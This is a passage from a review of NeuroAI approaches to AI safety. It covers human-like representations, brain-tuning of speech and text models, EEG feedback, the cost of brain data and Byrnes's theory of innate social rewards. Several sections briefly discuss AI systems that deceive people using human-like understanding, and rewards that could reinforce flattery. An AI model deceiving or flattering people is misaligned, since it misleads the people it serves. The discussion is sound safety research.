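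Mineault and colleagues recommend large online studies of what does and doesn't fool people, and recordings of how neurons respond to both attacked and clean pictures. The recordings matter for neural data augmentation. A digital twin is itself an artificial network, and one trained only on clean pictures may be fooled by attacks that wouldn't fool the animal. A student network that copies the twin would then have the same weakness. Guo and colleagues avoided this by training their model on the monkey's responses to attacked pictures, though its 21 recording sites cover only a tiny part of one brain area.

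## Are AI systems safer when they represent the world as people do?

Researchers can learn which things people treat as alike by asking them, without recording from any neurons. Asking costs far less than using electrodes, and the answers come from humans, whose concepts AI systems most need to follow.

Suppose a household robot steals some candy and its owner penalises it. The owner wants it to learn, without being told, that it shouldn't steal a bicycle either. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) uses a robot like this to explain why representations matter. The robot will draw the right lesson only if it represents stealing candy as similar to other thefts. If it groups actions by the objects involved, it may learn only to avoid candy.

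The argument for human-like representations is that a system which groups things as people do will generalise from instructions as people expect. This would help with robustness and with the part of specification that involves working out what people mean. A more ambitious hope is that human-like representations will also lead to human-like values. The case for this is much weaker, because a system could share people's concepts without sharing their aims.

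### How to collect people's judgments

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three pictures, called a triplet, and picks the one that doesn't belong. Someone who picks the bus from a dog, a fish and a bus has in effect judged that the dog and the fish are the most similar pair. THINGS, a widely used collection of such judgments, covers 1,854 objects with one picture of each. These objects form more than a billion possible triplets, so researchers ask participants about a sample and estimate the rest.

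People often disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out. On the THINGS dataset, random guessing matches a person's choice a third of the time, and even an ideal model could match it only about two thirds of the time. This disagreement is useful because it shows which cases people find unclear. Given a dog, a fish and a bus, a hard label records only that the bus is the odd one out, while a soft label might record an 80 percent chance that a person picks the bus, 15 percent for the fish and 5 percent for the dog.

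A network trained on labels written by people may still not represent the world as people do. Mineault and colleagues point out that 90 of the 1,000 categories in the standard version of ImageNet are dog breeds. That mix doesn't resemble what anyone sees in daily life, so there is little reason to expect a network that learns to separate those categories to end up with human ones.

### Do the most human-like models make fewer mistakes?

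In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths used over 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people to rank 491 image-recognition models by how closely their representations matched people's. They then compared how accurately models at the top, middle and bottom of the ranking classified pictures unlike their training data.

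| Test pictures | Five most human-like | Five nearest the average | Five least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs that fool most models | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| Paintings, toys, statues and so on | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

The most human-like models did best on every test, but the moderately human-like ones did worst. The same pattern appeared when the models had to learn new categories from a few examples.

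Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this for learning from few examples, using information theory. Imagine that Alice can see a new object and Bob can't. Alice tells Bob where it belongs by answering questions such as "is it closer to the dog than to the bus?" Let ε be the chance that the right answer in Bob's representation is the opposite of Alice's. Each answer then gives Bob this much usable information, in bits:

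C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

If Alice and Bob always agree, C is 1. If they disagree a tenth of the time (ε = 0.1), C is about 0.53 and Bob needs nearly twice as many answers. At ε = 0.5, C is 0 and Bob learns nothing. But at ε = 0.9, C is about 0.53 again, because Bob can reverse everything Alice tells him.

This derivation may not explain the data. The theory's low end describes a student whose similarities are nearly the opposite of a person's, but the five least human-like models were only the lowest-ranked of those tested. Almost all the models in one family, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so the upturn may be largely due to how engineers built and trained that family. The effects are also modest across the whole set. After correcting for ordinary accuracy, the correlation between a model's squared distance from average alignment and its accuracy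 on the three kinds of test picture was between 0.11 and 0.24. The link with learning from few examples was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the pictures that people had judged.

If the U-shape is real, a developer who makes a very unhuman model somewhat more human-like could make it less reliable.

### Training a model to group things as people do

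A comparison of existing models can't show that alignment causes the better performance. For that, somebody has to change a model's representations and see what happens. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, did this with a method called AligNet. The journal version, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), appeared in Nature under the same title. Human judgments are too expensive to collect by the million, so the researchers used a small set to build an artificial judge:

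1. They took a large vision model as the teacher and learned a linear transformation of its representations that made its odd-one-out choices match people's choices on THINGS, including how unsure people were. A penalty kept the transformation from scrambling what the teacher already knew about closely related objects.
2. They ran the ImageNet photographs through the teacher and sorted them into clusters, which roughly correspond to broad categories.
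3. They drew triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's soft labels.
4. They fine-tuned other vision models, the students, to give the same soft labels. A second penalty kept each student's weights close to their original values.

The fourth step works by turning similarities into probabilities. Say a student gives a similarity of 1 to the dog and the fish, 2 to the dog and the bus, and 0 to the fish and the bus. The softmax function raises e to the power of each similarity and divides by the total, so that the three results add up to 1. The training loss is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the three pairs, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. With invented numbers, and leaving out a scaling factor:

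| Most similar pair | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and fish | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| dog and bus | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| fish and bus | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The student starts with a loss of 0.69. Raising its similarity for the dog and the fish from 1 to 3 cuts the loss to about 0.04. Over many triplets, the student's representations of animals move closer together and away from those of vehicles. In one real model, lizards were close to some plants and fruits before training because of their colour, texture or background, and close to other animals afterward.

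To test the student models, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. The models' agreement with people's majority choice changed most on triplets from broadly different categories, rising from between 36 and 57 percent before training to between 66 and 69 percent after. Individual people matched the majority only 62 percent of the time, so the trained models predicted the typical answer better than a typical person does. The models also became more likely to be unsure about the triplets that people found hard. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to around 0.5.

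The students improved at other tasks too. When they had to recognise a category from a single example, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Every student also improved on the unaltered photographs that fool most models, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that these gains are comparable to those from methods designed for the purpose.

This is better evidence than the correlations because the researchers intervened. But some of the gain could come from learning about pictures from a large teacher model, rather than from the human judgments. When an aligned model and a baseline without the human alignment chose different pictures as the odd one out, every participant agreed more often with the aligned model. This shows that the human judgments changed how the model groups things, but not how much of the extra accuracy they account for.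 None of these tests involved an attacker.

Training networks on a different kind of human judgment may help them resist adversarial attacks. Mineault and colleagues describe a study in which people clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising it. Researchers then trained networks to attend to those parts. The networks relied less on brittle details, matched neurons in the inferior temporal cortex better and resisted L2 attacks better.

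Google DeepMind (2025) presented AligNet as a step towards more intuitive and trustworthy AI. That seems fair if "trustworthy" means making fewer baffling mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues themselves note that the method ignores context, that people and cultures differ in how they group things, and that perfect agreement with flawed human judgments may not be desirable.

### From pictures to values

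Wynn and colleagues tested whether human-like representations also help a system learn what people value. Their theory uses Gaussian process regression, a method that predicts the value of a new case from the values of similar ones. Take two actions that people have already rated and one new action. If each known action has similarity c to the new one, and the two have similarity p to each other, the predicted rating is

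c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

where y₁ and y₂ are the known ratings. Suppose that, on a scale from −3 to 3, stealing candy has a rating of −1 and stealing a quarter has −2, and that p is 0.5. A robot that gives stealing a bicycle a similarity of 0.6 to both will predict a rating of −1.2. A robot that gives it a similarity of 0.1 will predict −0.2, which is almost neutral. The second robot received the same feedback but learned much less from it.

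The researchers wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver or paying for coffee at a café. People rated how ethical each action was from 0 to 100, and other people rated how similar the two actions were in each of the 1,225 possible pairs. The researchers also took similarity ratings for the same pairs from 20 language models. The correlation between a model's similarity ratings and people's ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4 had the highest.

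Each simple learning agent used one set of similarities. The agent had 1,000 turns to choose among 25 of the actions, and after each turn it received a reward close to people's average rating of its choice. Then it chose among the other 25 actions without feedback. Agents with more human-like similarities chose better in this second phase. Alignment had a correlation of 0.63 with average rating and −0.69 with the number of immoral choices.

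During learning the benefit was weaker (0.36 for the average rating), and the more human-like agents made slightly more choices that counted as immoral. Wynn and colleagues found that these agents took more actions rated just below the cutoff of 50, but far fewer severely bad ones. The results were broadly similar for most of the ten qualities they tried, including honesty, fairness and loyalty. The exception was how difficult an action is, which depends on who is doing it.

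A control experiment shows how much the choice of similarity measure can matter. When the researchers treated actions as similar if their descriptions had similar lengths, the agent made 594 immoral choices in its 1,000 learning turns. When they used people's similarity ratings instead, it made 38.

These were simple agents, though. When Wynn and colleagues had nine large language models make the choices directly, the correlation between alignment and average rating fell to 0.1. Most of the models, including GPT-4, averaged less than one immoral choice, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers attribute this to the models' extensive training to conform to human preferences. GPT-4's similarities matched people's only moderately, so training on preferences seems to have produced good choices without very human-like similarities, at least on this easy test.

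### Is likeness to the brain measurable?

These studies all measured how closely models match people's judgments. Much of the case for NeuroAI concerns how closely they match brains, which is harder to measure. The best-known attempt is Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares models with many sets of brain recordings. It began with recordings from the visual areas used to recognise objects and later added language. In a typical comparison, researchers fit a regression that predicts the recorded responses from a model's features, much as a digital twin's readout does, and test it on pictures that weren't used in the fitting.

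If such scores worked well, engineers could raise them step by step until they had a brain-like model. Mineault and colleagues plotted the scores for nine visual datasets in order of model submission. The scores had stayed flat for about six years, while AI was reaching the top of other benchmarks within a few years of their release. They offer three possible explanations for the plateau.

The models may be too alike. Most submissions are networks that engineers trained for practical tasks, and they tend to learn similar representations. Comparing them therefore reveals little about what a more brain-like network would look like.

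The scores may also fail to distinguish between different kinds of model. Language models that learn by predicting the next word are good at predicting people's brain responses to speech, so some researchers concluded that the brain also works by predicting words. But representations from a system trained to translate German into English predicted responses to podcasts just as well, even though the listeners spoke only English and so were presumably not translating from German. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery*, add that within a single language model, the representations that best predict the next word are worse than others at predicting brain responses. They argue that language models match the brain because the models capture a wide variety of linguistic features, which many training objectives can produce.

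Finally, the scores are noisy. A regression often has far more weights than there are recorded responses, so it can fit the data in many ways. A model's score then depends partly on how many independent features it has, and small changes to the scoring procedure can change how the models rank.

Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well. It matters for safety because engineers can't tell from a high score what to copy. To infer the brain's objectives by comparing networks with recordings, researchers need data that distinguish between possible objectives. Mineault and colleagues therefore recommend using a wider variety of models and running experiments with stimuli for which the models make different predictions.

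### Do stronger models become more human-like anyway?

If AI systems come to represent the world as people do just by becoming more capable, there is less need to train them to do so. One version of this idea is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks trained on different data and tasks converge on the same statistical model of reality.

In vision, the evidence is mixed. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) found that as image-recognition networks improved, they became worse at modelling the inferior temporal cortex but better at modelling some aspects of primate behaviour. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that on three benchmarks, likeness to primate vision is levelling off or falling as models reach or pass human accuracy. They suggest that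 the models may use visual strategies that primates don't.

*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026), by contrast, found that the vision models that best matched human brain scans also resembled one another more and generalised better. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared brain activity with more than 600 vision and language models and found that, during training, the models' similarity to the brain rose before their performance did.

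These results may be compatible. Brain scans average over very many neurons, so a model could match them by getting the broad categories right even if it processes details differently from the brain. *MAME*, a study of which altered pictures look the same to people and to networks, found good agreement on high-level features but poor agreement on low-level processing. Agreement on broad categories may therefore do little to stop adversarial attacks.

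Larger language models seem to match brain activity better, but part of this may be an artefact of their having more features, which give a regression more predictors. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes several studies that found this trend and one that compared each trained model with an untrained model of the same design and dimensions. With that control, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

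*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) is more informative for safety because it examines aspects of meaning separately. Larger models' ratings of words were closer to people's on most aspects, but not on emotion or animacy (whether something is alive and acts by itself). When the study compared models with patterns of brain activity, model size made no difference for emotion or causality. These exceptions matter for safety because, to avoid harming somebody, a system has to represent which things can suffer, how they feel and what causes what.

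### Shared concepts and shared goals

Even if researchers closed all these gaps and a model grouped everything exactly as people do, it could still have different goals. A con artist, for example, needs to understand trust and distress well, and uses that understanding to take people's money.

If somebody reverses the sign of every rating in Wynn and colleagues' formula, so that stealing candy is rated +1 and stealing a quarter +2, the prediction for stealing a bicycle changes from −1.2 to +1.2. The robot with human-like similarities still learns faster, but it learns to steal. Human-like representations help a system generalise whatever values its training rewards. The agents in the experiment pursued what people valued because the researchers used people's ratings as the reward. If a system already has bad aims, understanding people better may even make it more dangerous, because it will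 be better at deceiving them.

A good reply is that nobody can train a system towards a goal it cannot represent. Feedback covers a limited number of cases, and many goals fit those cases equally well. If a system has no concept close to "harm", training it to avoid harm will teach it some other rule that gives the same answers in the training examples. Concepts shared with people make the intended rule easier to learn and substitutes less likely. Wynn and colleagues claim no more than this, calling representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning human values.

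The strength of this reply depends on which failures one expects. Shared concepts directly address the danger that a system will misunderstand what people want, but not the danger that it will understand and pursue something else, for which developers need some way to shape or check its goals. The reply is also weaker for large language models, which already have most ordinary human concepts, than for a robot that must learn its concepts from scratch.

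Real feedback also contains mistakes, and a fairer test would include some. Judging similarity as people do should help a system override a stray bad rating, because the ratings of similar actions would outweigh it. It would not protect the system against a consistent error, such as raters always preferring flattering answers, because the system would generalise that error too.

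## Can recordings of human brain activity teach AI what behaviour cannot?

One proposed remedy for consistent errors in people's ratings, such as favouring flattery, is to study the raters' brain activity while they judge.

Most training rewards a system only for its final output. Process supervision also rewards the steps that lead to that output. It has improved reasoning in language models, but Mineault and colleagues note that good step-by-step data are tedious and expensive to collect. They suggest brain recordings as another source, because brain activity reflects how a person reaches a decision.

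The idea is most attractive where people can't or won't report their own thinking. A driver who brakes before knowing why can't write out the steps behind the decision. People struggle to put some moral judgments into words, and they may want to hide whether they trust someone or intend to deceive them. Mineault and colleagues imagine a language model that generates hidden "brain tokens", a stand-in for a person's thought process, before it answers. So far, researchers have mostly built simpler models that learn to predict people's brain responses to stories or television.

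In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) makes the general argument that because all voluntary actions originate in brain activity, a brain recording may contain information that never shows up in what people do. Donoso works for a neurotechnology company, but the argument is sound. It leaves open whether the extra information is useful and whether a noisy recording captures it.

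### How brain-tuning works

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, worked with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen as a proxy for brain activity. Their method goes like this:

1. Eight people each listened to 27 stories from a podcast, 6.4 hours in all, while a scanner took an image of their brain about every two seconds.
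2. The researchers matched each image with the preceding audio, because blood flow lags behind brain activity by several seconds.
3. They checked how consistently each voxel responded when a person heard the same story again, and dropped the unreliable ones. That left 30,000 to 50,000 voxels per person, most of them in regions that process language.
4. They played the same audio to a speech model, averaged its outputs, and added a layer that turns this average into a predicted response for every voxel.
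5. They trained the new layer and the model's main layers together to reduce the squared difference between prediction and scan. Each person's scans produced a separate model.
6. They swapped the prediction layer for new ones and tested the changed model on other tasks.

The experiment used three speech models, each with about 90 million weights. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT had learned by filling in hidden stretches of audio, and Whisper had learned from audio with transcripts.

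To score a model's match with the brain, the researchers used it to predict brain responses to a story they had held back. For each voxel, they divided the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by the voxel's noise ceiling, an estimate of how much of its activity any model could explain. A correlation of 0.2 with a ceiling of 0.5 gives a score of 0.4. In the language regions, brain-tuning raised the average score by 30 percent for Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but produced no significant gain for Whisper.

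The researchers also tested how much the match depended on simple features of the sound, such as its pitch content or its sequence of speech sounds. They removed everything in a model's representations that they could predict from these features and measured how far the score fell. It fell less after brain-tuning in all three models, so their match with the language regions depended less on sound alone.

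### Did the models get better at anything else?

The brain-tuned models did better than the originals on every task except recognising emotions, where one improved slightly and two got slightly worse. Moussa and colleagues show these gains in charts but don't state the numbers. The biggest gains were in detecting which speech sounds a clip contains and in telling apart three kinds of test sentence. Neither task is obviously about meaning, since the sentence types differ mainly in the dialects and speech sounds they cover. The researchers have only indirect evidence that meaning helps, which is that performance on the same two tasks improved when they trained the speech model to imitate a text model.

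The control experiments rule out some simpler explanations. Extra training on the podcast audio changed little, and training on scans paired with the wrong audio made the models worse. The gains therefore depended on pairing the scans with the correct audio.

There is a harder problem. Moussa and colleagues also trained Wav2vec 2.0 on the internal representations of Llama 2 instead of the scans, and it did slightly better on the two tasks that brain-tuning had helped most. Llama 2 learned from text, which is a record of human behaviour, so on these tasks writing was at least as useful for training as brain recordings.

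With the same amount of brain data, the gains were also smaller for larger models. That is discouraging for efforts to improve today's leading systems, which are vastly larger than any of the models tested. But the gains grew with more brain data.

Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, followed up that second trend by training one model on brain recordings from three people who had each heard about 16 hours of stories. The tuned model needed about a fifth as much data from a new listener to predict that person's responses as well as the original model could at its best. With all the data, its scores were up to 50 percent higher than the original's. On the tests of speech sounds and sentence types, it eventually matched a model tuned on Llama 2 but didn't exceed it.

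The models seem to learn about brains, not just about scanners. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that tuning on fMRI also helps models predict recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, which pick up much faster changes. This makes brain-tuning valuable to neuroscientists, whether or not it improves AI.

### Text models and television

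Researchers have fine-tuned text models on brain data since at least 2019, when *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* showed that this made BERT, an early language model, better at predicting brain activity. *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to brain data from bilingual people.

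In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) also tried the reverse, training versions of BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model to be bad at predicting brain activity while remaining good at predicting words. Across more than 200 language tests, these models did worse than controls trained the same way with scrambled scans. Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment matters for linguistic competence. But the brains were responding to words, so erasing whatever predicts their response probably also erases some information about the words.

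Their models tuned towards the brain beat the same controls in every setting, but didn't always beat the original, untuned models. The comparison with the controls is also confounded, because the researchers had trained the controls to make poor predictions of scrambled scans. The two kinds of model therefore differed in their training objective as well as their data.

Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025), in *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, came closer to what matters for safety. They used brain scans of six people watching the sitcom *Friends*, with about 28 hours of training data per person, to train a model of video and sound to predict activity in the superior temporal sulcus, a region that helps people read one another's intentions. The tuned models got better at detecting sarcasm in sitcoms, even after the researchers removed all *Friends* clips. Training on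 the same episodes without the scans did not explain the gain.

The models did not get better at judging emotion or sentiment in YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. Mineault and colleagues hope that brain data will help AI cope with unfamiliar situations, but here the benefit was limited to material similar to what people had watched in the scanner.

### The null result on moral judgment

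Mineault and colleagues concede that nobody has yet clearly shown brain data improving a model in a way directly relevant to safety, and they mention a null result on moral decisions. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) reports such a null result. The study used existing scans of people who read short scenarios describing moral, immoral or neutral actions and rated each action from 1 to 4.

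Karpov and colleagues fine-tuned four text models, with between 108 million and 864 million weights, in a total of 450 training runs. Some runs used only labelled questions from ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgment, and others added the scans as a second target. The researchers also tried several ways of choosing which moments of a scan to use.

Accuracy below is the average on the standard ETHICS test questions. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity on scenarios the researchers had held back. They measured it before any fine-tuning and again after fine-tuning on both sources, but did not report it for the smallest model.

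| Model | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, labels and scans | Brain score before | Brain score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% | – | – |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% | 0.271 | 0.273 |

With scans added, two models were slightly more accurate and the other two were less accurate. These differences mean little, because the runs varied so much that only a very large benefit would have stood out. For example, three runs of DeBERTa with labels only gave an interval from about 50 to 90 percent.

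The brain scores, which are more informative, hardly changed, so the scans didn't make the models noticeably more brain-like. The models also matched activity in regions linked to moral reasoning no better than activity in visual regions, which served as a control. The experiment therefore never produced a model that represented moral situations as people do, so it can't show whether such a model would judge them better.

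Mineault and colleagues suspect there was too little data, and Karpov and colleagues also call for more. That is plausible, given how much the speech models depended on the amount of recording. Coarse data may also have contributed. Karpov and colleagues used scans that summarised the brain in 1,024 regions, while the speech studies used tens of thousands of voxels. Or moral judgment may produce a weaker or more variable signal than listening to a story does.

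Even a success would not by itself have justified the scans, because the people in the scanner had already rated every action, and ratings are much easier to collect. The brain data would also have had to improve the model more than additional ratings could.

### Signals that people can't hold back

Some researchers use electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through the scalp, to get feedback that people don't have to give deliberately. When somebody notices a mistake, the brain produces a characteristic signal within a fraction of a second. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that this signal is useful because it is involuntary, so a person can guide a robot without interrupting its work. Many earlier systems, however, needed recalibrating for each user.

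In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim (2025) used error-related brain signals to train a robot arm to reach around obstacles, and it learned faster than an arm trained on occasional rewards alone. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026), EEG feedback prompted an image generator to revise its pictures. When asked for seven ice cubes and three coins, the generator first drew the wrong picture and later got it right. Both systems are convenient, but a person could have given the same feedback by pressing a button.

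Donoso proposes going further and adding a brain signal to the reward that trains a chatbot. For a request x and an answer y, training would increase the average of

r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here r is the usual score learned from people's ratings, and B is a measured or predicted signal from brain regions that track value. The last term keeps the new model, π, close to the old one, π₀. The weights α and β set how much the second and third terms count.

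This could make flattery worse. Suppose two answers both score 3 on ratings, but the flattering one produces a brain signal of 0.8 and the honest one 0.3. If α is 1 and the last term is equal for both, the flattering answer's total is 0.5 higher, so training reinforces flattery. To avoid this, researchers would need to distinguish considered approval from momentary pleasure in the recordings. That requires examples already labelled as one or the other, and the labels would usually come from what people say and do. Experimenters can partly avoid this dependence by creating the state themselves, for instance by instructing people to lie, but a detector that works on instructed lies may miss spontaneous ones.

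Involuntary signals are also a privacy problem, because raters can't withhold their reaction to a mistake the way they can withhold an answer to a question. Donoso describes brain data as "an automatic and unfiltered product of human cognition" that might predict people's actions. He calls for stronger consent procedures, clear rules on ownership and anonymity, and protection for freedom of thought.

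### What is an hour of brain data worth?

Mineault and colleagues say that collecting brain data on a large scale is justified only if the data contain something researchers can't get from behaviour, or provide more information for the same money. To test the second possibility, they compare the bits per second that people convey by ordinary means with the bits per second that researchers can decode from the brain.

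| Source | Bits per second | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 39 | 140,000 |
| Speech decoded from electrodes in the brain | 13.33 | 48,000 |
| Most overt behaviour | 10 | 36,000 |
| Text decoded from fMRI | 6.95 | 25,000 |
| Spelling by EEG | 1.31 | 4,700 |

On these figures, if a participant earns the same wage in a scanner as at a desk, a bit from fMRI would cost 1.4 times as much as a bit from ordinary behaviour and 5.6 times as much as a bit from speech, even if the scanner were free. Scanners also need dedicated rooms, technicians and coolant for the magnets, which add to the expense.

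Recording from electrodes in the brain would be more cost-effective than recording ordinary behaviour only if surgery, equipment and staff together cost less than a third of the participant's wage. Even then, it would be less cost-effective than recording speech. Mineault and colleagues see more room for progress in implants and in functional ultrasound, which images blood flow with sound. They also cite a thin sheet of electrodes whose recordings were used to decode what an animal saw at 45 bits per second, though nobody had yet used it that way in people.

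The decoding rates may even overstate how much information comes from the brain recordings, because a text decoder can use a language model to guess likely words. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) reports that when researchers gave fMRI data to a small Llama model, the model largely bypassed the noisy scans and relied on predicting text. A model could bypass the hidden "brain tokens" in the roadmap in the same way.

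Still, 10 bits per second is a harsh benchmark for brain data, because a rater who picks the better of two answers supplies at most one bit. If each choice takes 30 seconds, that is at most 120 bits an hour. Donoso argues that researchers should count only the extra cost of putting an EEG headset on raters who are already at work, and by that standard even a weak signal could be worth the cost. But raters could also supply extra bits without a headset, by typing a sentence to explain their choice.

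The comparison's bigger weakness is that it counts the wrong kind of bits. Most of the decoders recover words that people heard or were trying to produce, which researchers can get more easily by other means. Their rates are a poor measure of how much a recording reveals about trust or intent. A few bits on whether a rater was being sincere could be more useful than thousands of bits of decoded speech, so the case for brain data depends mainly on the first option.

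None of these studies met that condition. The speech studies compared scans with a text model, and the text model did as well or slightly better. Policzer and colleagues didn't compare scans with viewers' own descriptions of the scenes. Karpov and colleagues added scans to human labels and found no reliable benefit.

A fair test would compare brain data with the best behavioural data from the same people, including their response times and explanations. Researchers could scan people while they rate honest and flattering advice, then ask them weeks later which advice had served them well. If the scans predicted the later answers better than all the behavioural data from the original session, they would contain information that the behavioural data lacked.

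## Can the brain's reward system show how to give AI good values?

Similarity judgments, ratings and brain scans all record what people value after years of learning. Byrnes proposes studying where those values come from. If people care about one another partly because their brains reward them for it, researchers could try to find out exactly what the brain rewards, leave out the parts they don't want, and use the rest as an AI system's reward.

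### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes revised his series on brain-like AGI in January 2026. Its second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, separates the parts of the brain that learn from scratch from those that don't. The parts that learn from scratch produce useless output early in life and become useful only through experience, like a neural network that starts with random weights. Byrnes calls them the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Mineault and colleagues report his estimate that the learning subsystem makes up 96 percent of the brain, while the revised posts say more than 90 percent by volume.

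On this account the cortex still has innate structure, because genes determine its layout and learning rules. Only its contents, the equivalent of a neural network's weights, start out random.

The steering subsystem is more like a long list of specific rules. In *Two subsystems*, the third post, Byrnes gives the example of an undernourished animal, whose steering subsystem makes it feel hungry, starts rewarding the cortex for finding food, and reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. An especially important job of this subsystem is to send rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. People and squirrels may have similar learning algorithms in their cortex, but if a human brainstem rewards social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts, they will learn very different things.

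Engineers know this effect from AI. *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a short talk Byrnes published in 2025, uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If somebody swapped the signs, the same program would become superhumanly good at losing.

Anyone who builds a brain-like AGI will have to choose its drives. Byrnes expects programmers to include the drives that intelligence requires, such as curiosity, and then add whatever suits their purpose, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Human social instincts, which underlie compassion, guilt and the sense of fairness, would be missing unless someone worked out how they operate and persuaded developers to include them. He doesn't think intelligence requires these instincts, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of them but still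 understand the world well.

In a later post, *Two paths forward*, Byrnes says he would instead like researchers to reverse-engineer the innate circuits behind people's social and moral intuitions, edit them, and install them in an AGI. He thinks, for example, that compassion for friends and pleasure in a rival's misfortune come from separate circuits, so engineers might strengthen the first and switch off the second. He expects side effects and acknowledges that some other kind and cruel drives may be impossible to separate.

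### How an innate circuit can respond to a learned idea

In Asterisk, Marblestone imagines making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, and on Byrnes's theory part of that feeling comes from the steering subsystem. But the cortex has to learn the concept of a scientist, and different neurons will represent it in different people, so evolution can't have wired shame to the right neurons in advance. If the brain learns the connection instead, something still has to supply the right answers for it to learn from.

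Byrnes's solution is that innate reactions supply them. He proposes that the brain contains a large number of small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, and that each learns to predict one innate reaction from activity in the cortex. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* works through the fear of spiders:

1. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to a small scuttling shape and triggers a jolt of fear.
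2. The same reflex pulls attention to the shape, so that the cortex is representing the spider and not whatever the person was daydreaming about.
3. A predictor receives signals from many neurons in the cortex. Neurons whose activity helps it predict the fear gain influence over it, and the others lose influence.
4. From then on, the idea of a spider activates the predictor, and the predictor's output can set off the fear by itself. The person now gets nervous on hearing that there is a spider behind them.

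This is ordinary supervised learning, with activity in the cortex as the input and the innate reaction as the label. Suppose the reaction has a strength of 1, the predictor starts at 0, and each encounter halves its error. Its predictions after the first three encounters are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875.

*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* discusses a simpler case, imprinting in goslings. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object and then follows it. Byrnes suggests that a crude visual detector trains a "mother" predictor during those hours, and then the training stops permanently. The predictor's output then becomes a reward for staying close. The gosling is born with this rule but has to learn what its mother looks like. The object it fixes on is nearly always the mother, but without her nearby, goslings will follow a boot or a box. An AGI with the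 right innate rule and the wrong early experience could similarly learn to value the wrong thing.

Caring about other people also requires the brain to register what they feel. Byrnes notes that the thought "his stomach is getting punched" resembles the thought "my stomach is getting punched", so a predictor that learned from a person's own cringing will also respond, though weakly, when they watch somebody else get punched. He suggests that faces, voices and other signs of people switch on a flag in the steering subsystem, and that the brain briefly stops attending to signals from its own body while the flag is on. A feeling that the cortex signals at that moment can then represent the other person's feeling.

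An innate circuit could combine this signal with how much one likes the other person. It might give a reward when a friend feels pleasure or an enemy suffers, which would produce both compassion and spite. Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want others to like them, because it is most active at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about them. Envy could work similarly, with a negative reward when someone else is happy and one is not. Since the mechanism can produce both kind and cruel motives, an engineer who copied it would have to get the details of each circuit right.

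### How much of this is established?

Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but calls the specific social circuits he proposes speculative and "oversimplified at best". Those circuits are the part of his theory that matters most for AI safety. His 26-page preprint (2026) still presents the theory as a sketch.

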